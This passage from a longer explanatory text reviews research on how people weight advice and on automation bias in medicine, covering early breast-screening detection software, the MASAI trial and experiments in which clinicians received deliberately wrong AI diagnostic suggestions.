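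People often lose this advantage. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick in 2009, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, participants chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half the cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. In the rest, their answer fell between one of the estimates and the average.

An average weight of 0.3 can therefore come from very different behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge keeps their own estimate 60% of the time, goes halfway 20% of the time and adopts the advice 20% of the time, regardless of how good it is on the case at hand. The average weight is 0.3. If the judge gave a weight of 0.3 every time, the advisor's typical error could be up to 2.4 times the judge's before the advice made the judge less accurate overall. With this mixture, the limit is only 1.2. Most of the error the advisor adds comes from the few cases of full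 adoption, because the advisor's contribution to the final variance grows with the square of the weight. If the judge instead keeps their own estimate 40% of the time and goes halfway in the rest, the average is still 0.3 but the limit is 1.7.

The limit of 2.3 for advisors presented as poor is therefore a best case, since it requires everyone to move about a third of the way toward the advice every time. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, gives some idea of how far people depart from this. It analyses more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies, using a statistical model that treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate choices. Compromise was the most common response overall. Full adoption was fairly rare, which is good when the advisor is weak. But studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined the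 advice more often than they compromised.

Choosing either the judge's or the advisor's estimate is sometimes better than averaging them. Soll and Larrick's *PAR model* compares the two strategies using three factors. P is the probability that the judge can tell who is more accurate, A is the gap in ability between judge and advisor, and R is redundancy, the degree to which their estimates rest on the same information and share the same errors. Averaging works better in most situations because it doesn't require knowing who is more accurate. Choosing works better when the gap is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows when both share a bias that averaging can't remove. A human who knows that their AI advisor is much weaker should therefore keep their own answer.

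Bednarik and Schultze add a third strategy, in which the judge weights the two estimates by how accurate each seems to be. If the judge knows the two error variances, weighting is always at least as good as averaging or choosing. Real judges have to guess the variances, so the model also covers wrong guesses.

In the earlier example, the advisor has twice the judge's typical error, and so four times the variance. A judge who thinks the advisor's variance is only double their own gives the advice a weight of one third and still reduces their typical error by 6%. A judge who wrongly believes the advisor has half their variance gives the advice a weight of two thirds, which raises their typical error by 37%. If that judge instead chose one estimate outright, they would adopt the advice completely and double their error. Misjudging the advisor's accuracy usually does less damage when the judge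 combines the two estimates than when they choose one, because combining leaves some influence with the better estimate.

However, choosing one answer can beat weighting both when the advisor is very bad. Suppose the advisor's variance is ten times the judge's, and the judge notices that the advisor is worse but puts the ratio at only 1.2. Weighting then increases the judge's typical error by 54%. Choosing adds no error, because the judge correctly sees who is better and keeps their own answer. People who know that they outperform a system but can't say by how much may do better to ignore it than to give it what feels like a fair share of the weight.

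### Numbers that people know to be useless

Disregarding advice may be harder than it sounds, because a number people have already seen can pull their estimates toward it even if they don't believe it means anything. A common explanation for this effect, called anchoring, was that people start from the number and adjust away from it but stop too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence for this one-way adjustment.

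Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (roughly, "The overuse of invalid advice"), tested whether people can ignore advice they know is worthless. He told participants that some of the numbers they saw were random, computer-generated and without any validity, but participants still did not discount those numbers completely. In four further experiments by Schultze and others, judges also moved toward advice they had been told was useless, and the shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice. This involuntary influence was no weaker for bad advice than for good.

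Schultze attributes the effect partly to people seeing some validity in the numbers despite the warning. He suggests that the rest comes from how people test an idea. Someone who sees the year 1830 asks whether the canal could have opened then, which brings to mind facts that would fit such an early date. These facts are still in mind when the person makes the final estimate.

According to Treffenstädt, Harvey and Fischer thought that people give a little weight to almost any advice so that advisors don't take offence and stop helping. Courtesy can hardly explain why anyone shifts an estimate toward a random number, but it may add to the weight people give a colleague's advice.

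Being influenced by a number is different from trusting it as advice. *Advice taking under uncertainty* presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary number. In four experiments, people gave the arbitrary numbers less weight than the advice but still moved their judgements toward them. How far they moved was related to their confidence only when they thought they were seeing advice, which suggests that they didn't regard the arbitrary numbers as informative.

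The harm from uninformative advice depends on how far off it is. In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer gave each student advice that was 15 to 75 years above or below their first estimate. Half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. The students' average error barely changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.4 years. Even the most distant advice moved their estimates by only about 20 years on average, and they gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth. Among the better-informed students, the weights were 0.27 to 0.33 for helpful advice and 0.18 to 0.29 for misleading advice, so they could tell the two apart, though not well.

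That advice could never be absurd, because it always started from the student's own answer, but a faulty program can produce absurd advice. If people move only 10% of the way toward the advice of an unbiased but very noisy system, the formula implies that seeing it makes them less accurate once its typical error exceeds 4.4 times their own. This qualifies the idea that a sceptical judge can always match their unaided score, because a judge who has seen the number may be unable to ignore it completely.

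People can move toward an AI's answer without anchoring on it. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that starting from a known figure is often sensible, as when a buyer values a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. A shift toward a number is evidence of anchoring only if the number carries no information, or if people move further than they meant to. Most experiments with AI advice can't distinguish anchoring from sensible use of the advice, because the AI's answer usually carries some information.

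### Algorithms as advisors

Some of the earliest of these experiments used statistical programs as advisors. In 1995 Lim and O'Connor asked people to make a forecast, showed them a statistical one and let them revise their own. Participants gave their own forecast about twice the weight of the program's, so the weight of advice was about a third, similar to the weight people give advice from other people. The program's forecasts were more accurate, but participants still favored their own even when they could see how the forecasts had turned out.

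In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, in which people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. The findings are compatible if people begin with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a similar pattern with human advisors, who lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

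When an algorithm is less accurate than its user, aversion to its advice protects the user, while appreciation puts the user at risk. Researchers have usually treated aversion as a problem because they had in mind algorithms that outperform people. But aversion can only protect users who see the algorithm's errors. A forecaster finds out next month whether the program was right, whereas a recruiter never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. People who have lost faith in a system also take less of its good advice, as well as less of its bad.

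Recent experiments have found more appreciation of algorithmic advice than aversion to it, though the size of the preference seems to depend on the task. Another team presenting at the same 2026 conference session as Helmer and colleagues reported appreciation and no aversion, both for advice from algorithms and for advice that combined human and algorithmic estimates. *Advice taking under uncertainty* found no difference between advice said to come from a person and advice said to come from a computer. None of these results suggests that people discount AI advice heavily enough to be safe from a weak system.

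Consulting the same system every day may also change how people make their own first estimates. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) asked 189 students to estimate the distances between European capitals. Some received advice from one earlier participant throughout, some from a different one each time, and some none. In this and two further experiments, receiving advice improved people's initial estimates on later questions, before they saw any new advice, particularly when the advisor was accurate. The researchers also warn that people with a single inaccurate advisor might pick up its tendency to guess too high or too low. If that happens with an AI, the user's errors become more like the system's, and the advice becomes less useful because it is less independent of the user's own estimates.

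Many people can now ask a second AI about the first one's recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied this with 69 people who played a city manager. They made an initial forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. When participants saw recommendations from both AI sources, they gave their initial forecast only about a third of the weight in their final one.

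If a person gives one third of the weight to their own estimate and splits the rest equally between two AI systems, and all the errors are independent, the systems' typical errors can be up to twice the person's before the advice does harm. If the two systems make identical errors, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model, the limit falls to 1.4 times the person's. This is because the person sees two opinions that agree but is in effect giving two thirds of the weight to a single opinion.

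## Breast screening with software that marked suspicious areas

In the experiments on estimates, judges always saw a definite piece of advice. Breast-screening software instead marks the places on an X-ray that might show cancer and leaves the rest unmarked, so people can also draw conclusions from a missing mark. An experiment published in 2004 suggests that missing marks led experienced staff to overlook cancers they would have caught on their own. The software was an early product, far less accurate than today's, but researchers studied its effect on people's decisions in unusual detail.

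### What the software did

In breast screening, trained staff called *readers* examine breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Their *sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom they recall, and their *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall.

*Computer-aided detection* software draws a reader's attention to suspicious parts of an image. The best-known early product, the R2 ImageChecker, analysed digitised mammograms and marked areas that looked abnormal. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. In early evaluations it marked up to 90% of cancers, but it placed an average of about two marks on each case, many of them false.

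Readers were supposed to examine the mammogram first, then check the marks for anything they had overlooked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out in *Computer Aided Detection* that the manufacturer warned users on the label not to drop a finding just because the device had failed to mark it. Readers who followed these instructions could only add recalls, so the software might cause false alarms but could never cause a reader to miss a cancer.

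On its own, the ImageChecker would have been much worse than its users at telling cancers from normal cases. In a large British trial, it correctly marked 45 of 60 cancers, about the share that readers recalled without it. But it also marked 99 of the 120 normal cases (82.5%), while readers wrongly recalled only 18% of normal cases.

### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, ran that trial for the UK's National Health Service. One aim was to test whether less qualified staff could use the software to replace a radiologist as the second reader of each mammogram. The 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. Each judged all 180 cases twice, at least a week apart, once with the marks and once without, in random order. Twenty of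 the 60 cancers were *interval cancers*, which doctors had diagnosed between screening rounds after a reader missed them.

The marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without the software and 24.2% with it. The researchers then designed a second experiment to favour the software. All 44 cancers in it had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred those that the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

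An average of zero could mean that readers ignored the marks. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) checked this by comparing each reader's two decisions about the same cancer. Readers reversed themselves on 422 of 2,988 occasions. When the software had marked the cancer correctly, 147 of the reversals were improvements and 113 were mistakes. When it had not, 73 were improvements and 89 were mistakes.

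Much of this is ordinary inconsistency, since experts often judge the same image differently on another day. But if the marks had had no influence, the balance between improvements and mistakes should have been similar in both groups, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Correct marks helped readers and missing or misplaced marks hindered them, for a net gain of 18 correct decisions, or 0.6 percentage points.

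The software could have helped much more only if readers had become far better at using it. Without its marks, readers missed 14% of the cancers that it marked correctly and 57% of those that it did not, so it mostly found cancers that they would have found anyway. If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and kept all their own detections, they would still have missed 14.3% of cancers. In practice, they continued to dismiss many correct marks, which were hard to tell from false ones.

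The largest change was in normal cases without marks. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these women when they worked alone but only 9.7% when they saw that the software had marked nothing. They apparently took the absence of marks as evidence that a woman was healthy, which was correct for these women. The improvement barely affected overall specificity because only 21 of the 120 normal cases had no marks.

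### Cancers that the software missed

The trial contained too few cancers without correct marks to show how readers respond to such cases. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. It had marked the wrong areas on another 11 and placed no marks on the other 9.

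Twenty readers from the original trial judged these cases with the software's output and caught only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison with unaided readers, but this result was so low that they needed to know whether the software or the difficulty of the cases was responsible. They recruited 19 other readers with similar experience and qualifications, who judged the same cases without the software and caught 68%.

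| Correct decisions | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong areas | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 30 normal cases | 90%* | 86%* |

*Difference not statistically significant.

The difference was not significant for correctly marked cancers either, but it was significant for the other two groups of cancers. It was largest, at 25 points, for cancers on which the software had marked nothing.

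Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to classify six of the cancers as probably undetectable. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with the software and 73% without it. For the remaining unmarked cancers, the figures were 33% and 54%. The harm therefore extended to cancers that readers could have seen.

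### Why a missing mark might mislead

One possible explanation is that readers searched less carefully. After using the software, they might have come to assume that it would find most cancers, and stopped looking too soon when it marked nothing. Earlier experiments had found similar lapses in people monitoring simulated aircraft instruments. Psychologists count this as a form of *automation bias*, in which people make errors because they rely on what a machine flags or fails to flag instead of checking for themselves.

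The other explanation is that readers did notice the abnormality but weren't sure what it was, and took the missing mark as reassurance. They would have been using the software to decide whether a finding was cancer, although its makers intended it only to help readers notice findings. In about a month of observation, researchers saw readers use it this way. Some cited the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman. Another decided, because of a mark, to recall a woman she would otherwise have "let go".

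The 2005 paper reports no direct evidence of less careful searching in either the trial or the follow-up experiment. In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues re-examined the paper forms on which readers in the original trial had drawn each suspicious area. With the software, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a cancerous area that it had not correctly marked, and 1.6 points more likely to note one that it had. But readers may not have drawn areas they saw and dismissed, so the forms can't show whether they searched less carefully or dismissed more of what they saw.

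Readers could also have changed how they made their first judgement, before seeing any marks. A reader who expects the software's marks may provisionally judge a doubtful case normal, wait for the software to flag it, and let the decision stand if no mark appears. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues point out that such a reader never drops a finding because a mark is missing, and so follows the label's instructions while still depending on the software.

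Readers can reasonably take some reassurance from a blank image, because the software marked most normal cases, but they can also take too much. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases. Readers who had learned from the trial how safe a blank image was would have badly overestimated its safety in the new set.

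### How far the 2004 result can be trusted

The researchers did not assign readers at random, because they set up the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The unaided readers may simply have been more willing to recall women. They recalled more normal cases (14% against 10%) and also more of the correctly marked cancers, where the software can hardly have misled anyone. If a 9-point difference between the groups applied to every type of cancer, about 16 points of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers would remain. This rough adjustment suggests that the result comes partly from a difference between the groups and partly from the missing marks.

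The researchers also chose the cases so that the software would fail often. It missed two thirds of the cancers, compared with a quarter in the original trial, and the researchers deliberately did not tell the readers. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful because fewer were distracting. A reader in ordinary practice might eventually learn that the software had become unreliable, although readers often wait months or years to learn about a missed cancer.

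Half of the cases were cancers, whereas in real screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. This can't explain the difference between the groups, since both saw the same cases, but it may have changed how both groups read them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a missing mark can cause a reader to miss a cancer, but it can't reliably show how often this happened in clinics.

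Alberdi and colleagues report that other laboratory studies found similar effects. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same images with marks of varying quality, and less accurate marks led the radiologists to miss more cancers in unmarked areas. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without the software. With the software, the radiologists were better at finding visible cancers that it marked and worse at finding those it left unmarked.

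But the software could also raise sensitivity overall. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers. With the software, the share of cancers they caught rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. They became more willing to recall women in general, so whether the software improved their decisions depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

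### Did the software harm the best readers?

The same research group later asked whether the original trial's average effect of zero hid gains for some readers and losses for others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues scored each reader's skill and each cancer's difficulty using the readings done without the software.

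A reader's skill score is the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of normal cases they recalled. A reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of normal cases scores 0.6. A reader who recalls every woman, or recalls women at random, scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. A cancer's difficulty is the share of readers who missed it. Difficulty ranged from 0, for the 18 cancers that every reader caught, to nearly 1.

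The researchers then fitted two statistical models, which estimate the probability that a reader of a given skill recalls a cancer of a given difficulty. One model used the readings with the software and the other those without it. The estimated effect of the software is the difference:

effect = probability of recall with the software − probability of recall without it

Each model could include terms such as the square of the difficulty, or skill multiplied by difficulty. An automated procedure added and removed terms one at a time, keeping only those that improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. Both final models included terms that combined skill and difficulty, so the software's estimated effect depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the cancer.

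The researchers used a plot of these estimates to decide how to group the readers and cancers, then compared the groups' actual decisions. Sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) among the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, but fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) among the six most skilled readers on the 15 difficult cancers.

The two effects are closer in size than they look. The small improvement applies to almost 2,000 decisions and adds about 32 detections, while the large decline applies to only about 90 decisions and adds about 13 misses.

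There are good reasons to doubt the second result. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, so the confidence intervals make the findings look more certain than they are. The six readers were also put in the top group because of their scores without the software, which were probably helped by luck. We would expect such scores to fall somewhat on a second reading even if the software did nothing (*regression to the mean*). Without the software, the six caught 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers caught 29%. A decline of 14.5 points leaves the six at about 26%, close to the others, as would happen if their advantage on these cancers had been luck.

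Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not significantly affect their results, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and a correlation across all 60 cancers is weak evidence about six readers on 15 of them.

The 2008 analysis of individual areas is less prone to this problem, because it scored skill and difficulty using readings both with and without the software. It also found that the best 10–20% of readers did worse with the software on moderately difficult cancers. But this result is for areas the software had marked correctly, so false reassurance from missing marks can't be the cause. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted these readers, or that the readers had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful area made them less suspicious.

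Taylor and colleagues, who ran the original trial, had tested whether the software affected more and less able readers differently and found no evidence that it did. They measured ability across all the cancers, so they could have missed an effect limited to the difficult ones. But both results come from the same 50 readers, and the evidence that the software harmed the best of them depends on six people. In the ten datasets described earlier, strong and weak performers also used advice in much the same way. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the software harms the best readers.

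The reanalysis is more convincing about the software's errors. The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it helped less with the cancers where readers most needed help. In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues had already suggested that developers might improve such a tool more by tuning it to the cancers readers tend to miss than by raising its average accuracy.

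### What happened in American clinics

The software spread quickly in the United States, especially after Medicare, the public insurer, began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used computer-aided detection for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Clinic records show how it performed with real patients, although clinics and radiologists chose whether to use it.

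Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 facilities in three states adopted the ImageChecker. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the rate of biopsies, in which doctors remove tissue for testing, rose by about 20%. The rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% was not statistically significant, and the facilities found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after. The main harm was more false alarms, whereas in the 2004 experiment it was missed cancers. Only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, too few to rule out a change of several points in sensitivity in either direction.

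The harm looked smaller in a later, larger analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarises. It covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. At those 25 centres, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

Those records come mostly from the years when radiologists were still getting used to the software and many clinics still used film. Data from 2003 to 2009 cover only digital mammograms. In that period, 271 radiologists read about 496,000 mammograms with computer-aided detection and 130,000 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was significant. The results were much the same after researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

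The strongest sign of missed cancers comes from 107 of these radiologists who sometimes used the software and sometimes didn't. Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill between users and non-users. The odds that they caught a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). A radiologist who catches 87% of cancers without it would catch about 78% with it. But the interval extends almost to no effect, and the researchers did not randomly assign which mammograms were read with the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways they could not adjust for.

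The clinical records give no good reason to think that the software made radiologists more accurate. They show more false alarms in the early years and weak evidence of missed cancers later. By then, computer-aided detection was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

### Screening with current AI

Modern systems learn from large collections of mammograms and usually give each examination a risk score as well as marking suspicious areas. Many are no longer clearly weaker than the people they advise. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from the British screening service. The AI alone caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, though its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the study followed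 the women for 39 months and so included cancers found long after the screening. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes another system that, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists.

The most important trial so far is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the ordinary programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

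The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result. This is a good test for the kind of harm the 2004 experiment suggested, because the rate should have been higher with AI if low scores and missing marks had falsely reassured radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The difference was not significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had to do 44% fewer readings with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

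MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, so it can't isolate how the marks affected an individual radiologist. The AI also determined which examinations got a second reader, and the gain may have come partly from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest cases. False reassurance remains possible in individual cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to only 45% of interval cancers in Norwegian data. Radiologists can also still follow a wrong suggestion about how suspicious a mammogram is. But the ImageChecker's record is no guide to how often such errors happen now, because that software marked the mammograms of most healthy women, missed most of the difficult cancers, and was much less accurate than the people using it.

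## Doctors given wrong AI suggestions

The early breast-screening software only marked places on an X-ray. Newer medical tools often name a diagnosis or a risk category, and researchers have tested what doctors do when that answer is wrong. In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors.

How alarming these results are depends on what wrong advice is compared with. In an invented example, a doctor is right 60% of the time alone, 80% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 30 percentage points, but wrong advice makes the doctor only 10 points worse than working alone. The other 20 points are the improvement that right advice would have brought.

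### Wrong advice compared with right advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

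Radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so these figures don't show whether or how far the suggestions lowered their accuracy, though people often describe them as a fall. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, overall accuracy works out to about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The suggestions therefore lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy only if those radiologists would have rated more than about 62% of the mammograms correctly on their own. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, which is higher than the accuracy of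 either less experienced group.

Chatbots pose the same problem, but they give reasons as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

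Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points.

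The effect on the three flawed cases must have been larger than these averages. If the planted errors didn't affect the three sound cases, the 14-point average difference implies a difference of about 28 points on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so the difference was probably even larger among those who did.

Both groups in the trial had access to ChatGPT-4o, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a notice for a talk by one of the researchers, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the trial had no such group.

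The closest figure to an unaided score comes from the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Physicians in that trial scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Access to the chatbot therefore raised scores by 28 points, the same amount that a flawed recommendation was estimated to lower them in the later trial. Physicians who received wrong advice may simply have lost the help that right advice gives and scored about what they would have alone. The comparison is loose because the trials involved different physicians, and the 85% scored with error-free advice in the later trial suggests that its cases were easier or its participants better. Still, the later trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than none.

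### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The clearest evidence of impairment comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read cases, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were suddenly failing, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination of these.

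Participants first judged two cases without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another predicted heart failure for overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

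Unaided clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5). Clinicians made three judgements per patient, so the biased models caused about one extra mistake for every three patients. The Hospitalist reports that most of the drop came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses the patients didn't have.

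Tiredness can't explain the drop in accuracy. Participants always did the unaided cases first, but their accuracy rose on the later cases that came with the standard model's predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether explanations would help clinicians spot a biased model. Half of the participants saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced each prediction. The highlighted areas included body fat and bone, which have little to do with the diagnosis, so they should have exposed the bias. Yet the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points over predictions without explanations was not significant, with an interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may have helped a little, but they did not prevent the harm. In the University of Michigan article, Jabbour accounts for this by saying that clinicians have to understand both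 the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who takes a highlighted area as a sign of disease will find the prediction more convincing, whatever the area contains.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) also included a comparison without AI help, and it used real errors made by commercial detection software. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. The researchers took 20 brain scans from a practice that routinely used the software. In ten scans, the software had raised at least one false alarm, usually by mistaking a loop or a harmless widening of a vessel for an aneurysm. In the other ten, it had found a real aneurysm and made no mistakes.

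Nine radiologists read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. They rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table compares their readings of the same scans.

| Without software → with software | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated "certainly no aneurysm" (of 30) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
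| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for false alarms | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Sensitivity (per aneurysm) | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity (per patient) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

Only the inexperienced radiologists significantly changed their ratings of false alarms. They became less sure that healthy arteries were healthy and recommended more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans. But they also found every aneurysm with the software, after missing almost a third without it. The software made them much better at finding disease and apparently worse at ruling it out, although the fall in their specificity was not statistically significant.

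The software's benefit probably looks larger here than it would in practice. Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the software had found the aneurysms, and did not test how radiologists respond when it misses one. The experiment also encouraged the radiologists to trust the software, by first showing them five examples of its correct findings and then having them look at its marks before the original images.

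*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another small experiment, which did look at missed disease. Ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This agrees with the 2004 experiment on missing marks, but here the same people read the cases both ways, so a difference between two groups of readers can't explain the result. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that gaze patterns changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that AI errors can affect how readers search an image as well as how they interpret what they find.

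### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who use a bad system for long enough notice that it is bad. Its two online experiments involved 223 physicians, who each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

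In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of the AI's label. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and only 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second. The wrong labels thus produced evidence that seemed to support them, because physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI expected to respond.

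A physician could have detected this by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same label. But physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their rating was about right for the other patients, at 51.0, but too high for the "highly sensitive" patients, whom the AI had recommended for treatment, at 69.5.

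In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

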